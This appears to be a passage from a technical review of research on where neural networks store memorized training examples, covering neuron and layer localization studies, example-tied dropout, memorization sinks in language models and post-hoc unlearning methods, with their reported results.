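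If a network stored an example in its critical neurons, resetting those neurons should remove it. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, tried this as a method of unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished network. They adapted the neuron search to find the critical channels for about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These channels held about 16% of ResNet-18's parameters. They reset the channels, retrained them on the remaining data, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch without the 5,000 images. Ideally, the two networks would be equally accurate on those images.

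| Channels reset (16% of parameters) | Excess accuracy on the removed images |
|---|---|
| Random, with the same number per layer as the neuron search | 18.6 points |
| Chosen by the neuron search | 13.3 points |
| Chosen by Torkzadehmahani and colleagues' own method | 2.9 points |

The neuron search did better than chance, so it finds parameters that matter for these images. But resetting the same number of parameters in channels chosen by another method removed far more of the images' influence. Like the search, the better method selects whole channels and weights each parameter's gradient by the parameter's size. It differs mainly in scoring all the channels at once for a batch of images, instead of stopping as soon as each image's prediction flips. The experiment is an imperfect test of the 2023 claim, because Torkzadehmahani and colleagues didn't specifically select memorized images.

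In image generators, too, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found that deleting a few weights thought to store a memorized image hid the image without erasing it from the network. Their paper, *Finding Dori*, also found that different methods picked inconsistent weights for the same image.

There is therefore good evidence that the prediction on a memorized example depends on only a few neurons, at least for mislabeled images in ResNet-9. This doesn't mean that those neurons alone store the example.

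### Later tests of the layer claim

Dankers and Titov's main experiments come closest to repeating the layer tests outside image classification. Dankers and Titov trained four pretrained language models, each with 12 layers, on 12 classification tasks, from judging grammar to sorting news by topic. In each task, 15% of the labels were wrong. They retrained layers on clean data and also swapped layers for the corresponding ones in a twin model trained on the correct labels.

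Changing any one layer usually undid less than 15% of the memorization. In the two tasks described in most detail, undoing it completely required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. This supports the claim that memorization is spread over many layers, and it fills a gap in the 2023 evidence. If two layers each held a full copy of a wrong label, resetting either one alone would change nothing, so both would look redundant. Resetting many layers together can check for such copies.

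Dankers and Titov also found that some layers mattered more than others. Replacing the bottom six layers kept the models from settling on the wrong labels in every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect in only a few. The better a model generalized on a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorization. The idea that early layers generalize and later ones memorize therefore holds only as a tendency, and its strength depends on the task. These results describe the mislabeled examples as a group, and Dankers and Titov note that memorization of single examples could still be more localized.

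Two studies of image networks found memorization in early layers. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) studied networks trained without labels and found strongly memorizing units throughout, including in the first layers, although memorization per layer tended to rise with depth. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that the neurons critical to memorizing examples from minority groups were spread over several early layers.

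Research on larger language models mostly concerns verbatim memorization. Researchers typically test for it by giving a model 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 32. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how training produced verbatim memorization in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. The influences behind memorized passages were spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers. When they set a tiny fraction of the billion-parameter model's parameters to zero, mostly in the lower layers, the model could no longer reproduce the sampled passages, but its predictions on other text changed little.

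This matches the 2023 finding that a small intervention can disrupt a memorized output. But in the models with up to a billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) disrupted many passages at once. This suggests a shared mechanism for recalling text more than separate neurons for each example. The head may be needed to retrieve the passages without being where they are stored.

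Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared six families of language models in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They measured the probability of the next token at each layer and saw it jump in the late layers for both memorized and unmemorized text, so the jump appears to be part of producing output in general. A memorized answer that becomes readable only in the late layers is therefore weak evidence for the last-layer hypothesis. In the two models they examined closely, the attention heads that mattered most for memorized text were mainly in the early and middle layers. Across all the models, the pattern over layers was similar within a family and differed between families, much as the critical layers in the 2023 paper changed with the architecture.

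Other results give late layers a larger role. In Du and colleagues' addition model, restoring neurons in the higher layers to their pre-memorization activity removed most of the wrong answers and barely reduced performance on new problems. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) divided the passages that Pythia models reproduce into those a model can guess because the opening largely determines the rest, as in repetitive text or code, and those it has to recall. The models relied on attention in the lower layers for guessed passages and in the last layers for recalled ones.

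A model may be able to complete a guessable passage without having trained on it, in which case the passage isn't memorized by Feldman's definition. Some of the evidence that memorization sits in lower layers could come from such passages. That is less likely for Eichin and colleagues' results, because they excluded code and passages with repeated sequences. Their evidence is also more direct, since they switched parameters off, while Dentan and colleagues inferred the location from separate networks trained to classify patterns of attention. But Eichin and colleagues tested only verbatim memorization in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings extend to wrong labels or to image networks.

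## Can memorization be steered into chosen neurons and removed?

Memorization in an ordinarily trained network is spread over many layers, so anyone who wants to delete it has to find it first. In the last part of their 2023 paper, Maini and colleagues tried to avoid this search by choosing before training which neurons would hold the memorized examples. Their earlier neuron search had suggested that this was possible, because switching off a few neurons was enough to change the prediction on a mislabeled image and did relatively little other damage.

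### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at every training step. In example-tied dropout, the selection depends on the training example. For an illustrative layer with 100 channels, it works like this:

1. Before training, choose 40 channels that will always be active.
2. For each training image, draw a few of the other 60 channels at random, say 12. These are the image's memorization neurons, and they stay the same throughout training.
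3. Whenever that image comes up, use the 40 always-active channels and the image's own 12. Set the other 48 to zero and adjust the parameters as usual.
4. After training, set all 60 memorization neurons to zero and use only the 40.

With 50,000 images, each memorization neuron in this layer is used for about 10,000 of them, so only the combination of 12 neurons is specific to one image. The always-active channels have to work for every image, which should favor features many images share.

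Maini and colleagues added example-tied dropout after each layer of ResNet-9 and trained the network with 10% label noise. The table shows its accuracy before and after they switched off the memorization neurons.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Clean training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
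| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

A network that had never trained on the wrong labels would still sometimes give them by chance. On CIFAR-10, the final network misclassifies 17.3% of new images, and a randomly chosen wrong label would match about one in nine of those errors, or 1.9% of all images. The remaining 3.1% is therefore close to the rate expected with no memorization of wrong labels.

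Some memorization of correctly labeled training images probably remains. After the switch-off, accuracy on them was still 8.1 points higher than on test images, down from 20.6 points. The gain in test accuracy is between the same network before and after the switch-off, so it doesn't show that the method beats ordinary training.

Most of the clean images that the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, exceptional or mislabeled in the original dataset. By Feldman's argument, some exceptional images are worth memorizing, but the method makes the network forget them along with the mislabeled ones.

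Using a smaller network or ordinary dropout did not have the same effect. When Maini and colleagues trained a network with 40% of the original's parameters, it still learned 99.8% of the wrong labels, and a network with ordinary dropout learned 99.5%.

Raising the share of always-active neurons from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean training images after the switch-off from 86.9% to 95.0%, but it also increased accuracy on wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%. With more always-active neurons, more of the memorization ends up in them.

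### Minority groups

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied the method to a different problem. In CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, the task is to distinguish blond hair from other hair. Fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, so a network can do well on average by using gender as a shortcut. Such a network fits the blond men in the training set but often misclassifies new ones.

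The researchers first ran the 2023 neuron search on 100 images of blond men and 100 other images. The network's predictions flipped after fewer neuron removals on the blond men than on the others. In about 75% of cases, switching off the critical neurons for one image of a blond man improved test accuracy on the worst-performing group.

They then trained larger networks with example-tied dropout at a single point and compared accuracy on the worst-performing group. The last column shows accuracy after they also retrained the final layer on data with balanced classes.

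| Dataset | Ordinary training | FairDropout | FairDropout with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color) | 69.1% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.1% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Waterbirds (land and water birds) | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 70.3% |

FairDropout improved on ordinary training in all five datasets, but it added little on Waterbirds, where retraining the final layer of an ordinary network already reached 89.0%. Its performance also depends heavily on the settings. In one comparison on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 71.7% with 20% of the neurons always active, but with 50% it was 56.1%, well below ordinary training.

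These gains may be compatible with Feldman's argument that memorizing rare examples helps, because his argument is strongest for groups that appear once. CelebA's training set contains 1,387 blond men, which may be enough for a network to learn what they have in common. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that memorization can be beneficial and leave the question open. They didn't verify that the always-active neurons memorize less.

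### Why natural text is harder to remove

Language models memorize passages that appear repeatedly in their training data, which creates privacy and copyright problems. Developers usually try to delete these passages from the model after ordinary training, an approach called post-hoc removal. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether post-hoc removal works better on some kinds of text than on others.

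They trained a model with about 344 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The training data included 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. For comparison, they trained a second model on data in which the repeated stories had random tokens attached. They then tried two existing methods of finding and switching off the neurons behind the memorized text. One learns which neurons to prune, and the other, integrated gradients, scores neurons by their contribution to the output.

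With both methods, removing the natural stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. The contrast was sharper for integrated gradients, which removed the random strings very effectively but the natural stories poorly.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, where the same parts of a network serve both memorized content and general ability. A model can use much of what it has learned about grammar and plot to predict the next word of a memorized story, but not to predict a random string. The training curves fit this explanation, because loss on the repeated stories and on new stories fell together, whereas networks tend to memorize noisy labels in a separate, later phase.

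A random wrong label resembles a random string, since nothing else in the data supports it. The near-complete removal of wrong labels on CIFAR-10 may therefore be an easy case, and it doesn't imply that memorized natural text can be removed as cleanly.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that ordinary training favors entanglement. In simple linear networks, training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. Suppose a passage activates two features equally, one that other text shares and one unique to the passage, and the output has to rise by 1. A weight of 1 on the unique feature alone has a squared size of 1, while weights of 0.5 on both features have a total squared size of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Training therefore tends to change the weight on the shared feature too. The proof assumes that such a shared solution also fits the rest of the training data, which may not hold in a real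 language model.

### Why separating the gradients failed

To keep the two kinds of learning apart, Ghosal and colleagues divided the neurons in each MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) into memorization neurons and general neurons. Repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons, and all other stories only the general neurons.

This made the model worse at predicting new stories even before they removed anything. The general neurons could no longer learn grammar and vocabulary from the repeated stories.

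Removing the memorization neurons then did further damage, which grew as training went on. The cause is co-adaptation. Ordinary stories could not change the memorization neurons, but those neurons were still active while the model processed the stories. If an output should be 10 and the memorization neurons contribute 2, the general neurons learn to supply the other 8, so deleting the memorization neurons leaves an output of 8.

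Ghosal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified linear network. After N further steps at learning rate γ, the gap between the edited model and one that never saw the memorized example is at least proportional to N·γ(1 − γ)ᴺ. This lower bound grows only for about the first 1/γ steps and then shrinks, so it doesn't show that the dependence keeps growing, though they say it matches the growing damage in their experiment.

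*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a more direct remedy for co-adaptation. Its method also restricts which parameters the unwanted data can update. But it sets the removable parameters to zero whenever the model trains on data it should retain, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

### Memorization Sinks

Ghosal and colleagues' own solution adapts example-tied dropout to text. Each document gets an identifier. In the larger experiments, this is a hash, a number computed from the document's tokens. In the main small-scale experiment, all documents share 70% of the neurons in each MLP, and the other 30% are memorization neurons, or "sinks". The identifier determines which 30% of the sinks are active for a document. In a layer of 100 neurons, a story uses the 70 shared neurons and the same 9 of the 30 sinks each time it appears. After training, the developer deletes all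 the sinks.

The shared neurons can learn from every document, including repeated ones. They can't come to rely on a particular set of sinks, because the active sinks change from document to document.

Memorization could still build up in the shared neurons. The method relies on training on other documents to weaken it, as in second-split forgetting. Every document updates the shared neurons, but only some documents update any given sink. In simplified form, the memorized signal after N steps, k of them on the repeated passage, is

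shared neurons: k·a − (N − k)·b

sinks: k·a − p·(N − k)·b

Here a is the amount each appearance of the passage adds, b is the amount each step on another document removes, and p is the share of other documents for which a sink is active. If a = 1, b = 0.02 and p = 0.3, and the passage appears once every 40 steps, then over each 40-step cycle the shared neurons gain 1 − 39 × 0.02 = 0.22, while the sinks gain 1 − 0.3 × 39 × 0.02 ≈ 0.77. General knowledge doesn't fade from the shared neurons this way, because many documents reinforce it.

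The researchers checked this by showing a model one story every 40 steps. Under ordinary training, the loss on the story repeatedly fell when the story appeared and rose again between appearances. With sinks, these swings were smaller late in training and the loss stayed lower, as expected if the sinks retain the story.

On TinyStories, a model with its sinks deleted predicted new stories about as well as an ordinarily trained model, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. Deleting the sinks removed much of the memorization but not all of it. The model's loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them.

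Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, and a small part was repeated TinyStories documents. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. The loss on new stories stayed close to that of ordinarily trained models, so the models kept the benefit of seeing the stories repeatedly.

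Closing half of the gap is a much weaker result than the one for wrong labels on CIFAR-10. These experiments also measured loss, which doesn't directly show whether a model can still recite a story. Ghosal and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the method resists deliberate extraction attacks and how it affects abilities that appear only in larger models.

The method also depends on giving every copy of a document the same identifier. In the small-scale tests, it still worked when up to 10% of the repeated appearances had a wrong identifier, but it worked much less well at 50%. Real text collections contain many near-copies, and changing even one word usually changes a hash of the tokens. A developer would therefore need a reliable way to group near-copies before training.

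### How far post-hoc removal can go

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that removing memorization after training is fundamentally limited, but they tested only two methods on small models. Two later methods removed much more memorization, though with drawbacks.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the company Goodfire targeted memorization using the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends when the model's parameters change. Changing weights that many examples use strongly affects the average loss, while the loss stays nearly flat when the weights changed serve only a few memorized passages. The researchers split the weights of selected layers into components and deleted those with the lowest curvature. This requires no list of passages to remove, although they used known memorized passages to choose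 the settings.

They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. The share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that trains on a list of passages to forget left 60% of the quotations intact.

The edit raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

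| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its recall of facts declined most for the rarer kinds, such as the names of companies' chief executives.

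These losses are consistent with entanglement, since arithmetic and factual recall seem to use some of the same weights as recitation. But logical reasoning stayed intact, so the losses don't extend to every general ability. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes the method as immature and says its edits may be heavy-handed. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

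They also edited a vision transformer trained with 10% label noise. After the edit, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing memorization after training can thus nearly match example-tied dropout on wrong labels, which supports the view that wrong labels are an easy case.

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed memorized passages one at a time. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to the model's internal state. They changed this list so that it pushed the model less toward the memorized next word, rather than switching the neuron off.

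They tested 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce, making at most five changes for each. They then generated 21 continuations per passage and counted the passage as recoverable if any closely matched the original. After these changes, 24% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with only 2% when up to 20 changes were allowed. Switching the selected neurons off entirely left 72% to 87% recoverable. In the 2023 image experiments, switching off about five neurons was enough to flip a memorized label, but the comparison is loose because the two studies selected neurons differently and flipping one label is easier than preventing a whole passage.

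A single removal hardly affected general benchmarks, but it did disrupt some of the model's correct predictions of the same words in other contexts. Edits with up to five changes disrupted 19% of those predictions, and edits with up to 20 changes disrupted 53%.

The damage also accumulated. After 50 removals with up to five changes each, perplexity rose by only 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, it rose by 53 on average, and accuracy on a test of factual questions fell by 15 points. The rise in perplexity ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the removals. An earlier editing method, REVS, was far more stable over 100 removals but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for the newer method. On the other three models that Hakimi and colleagues tested, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than the newer method, so the newer method's advantage on OLMo-7B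 may not carry over.
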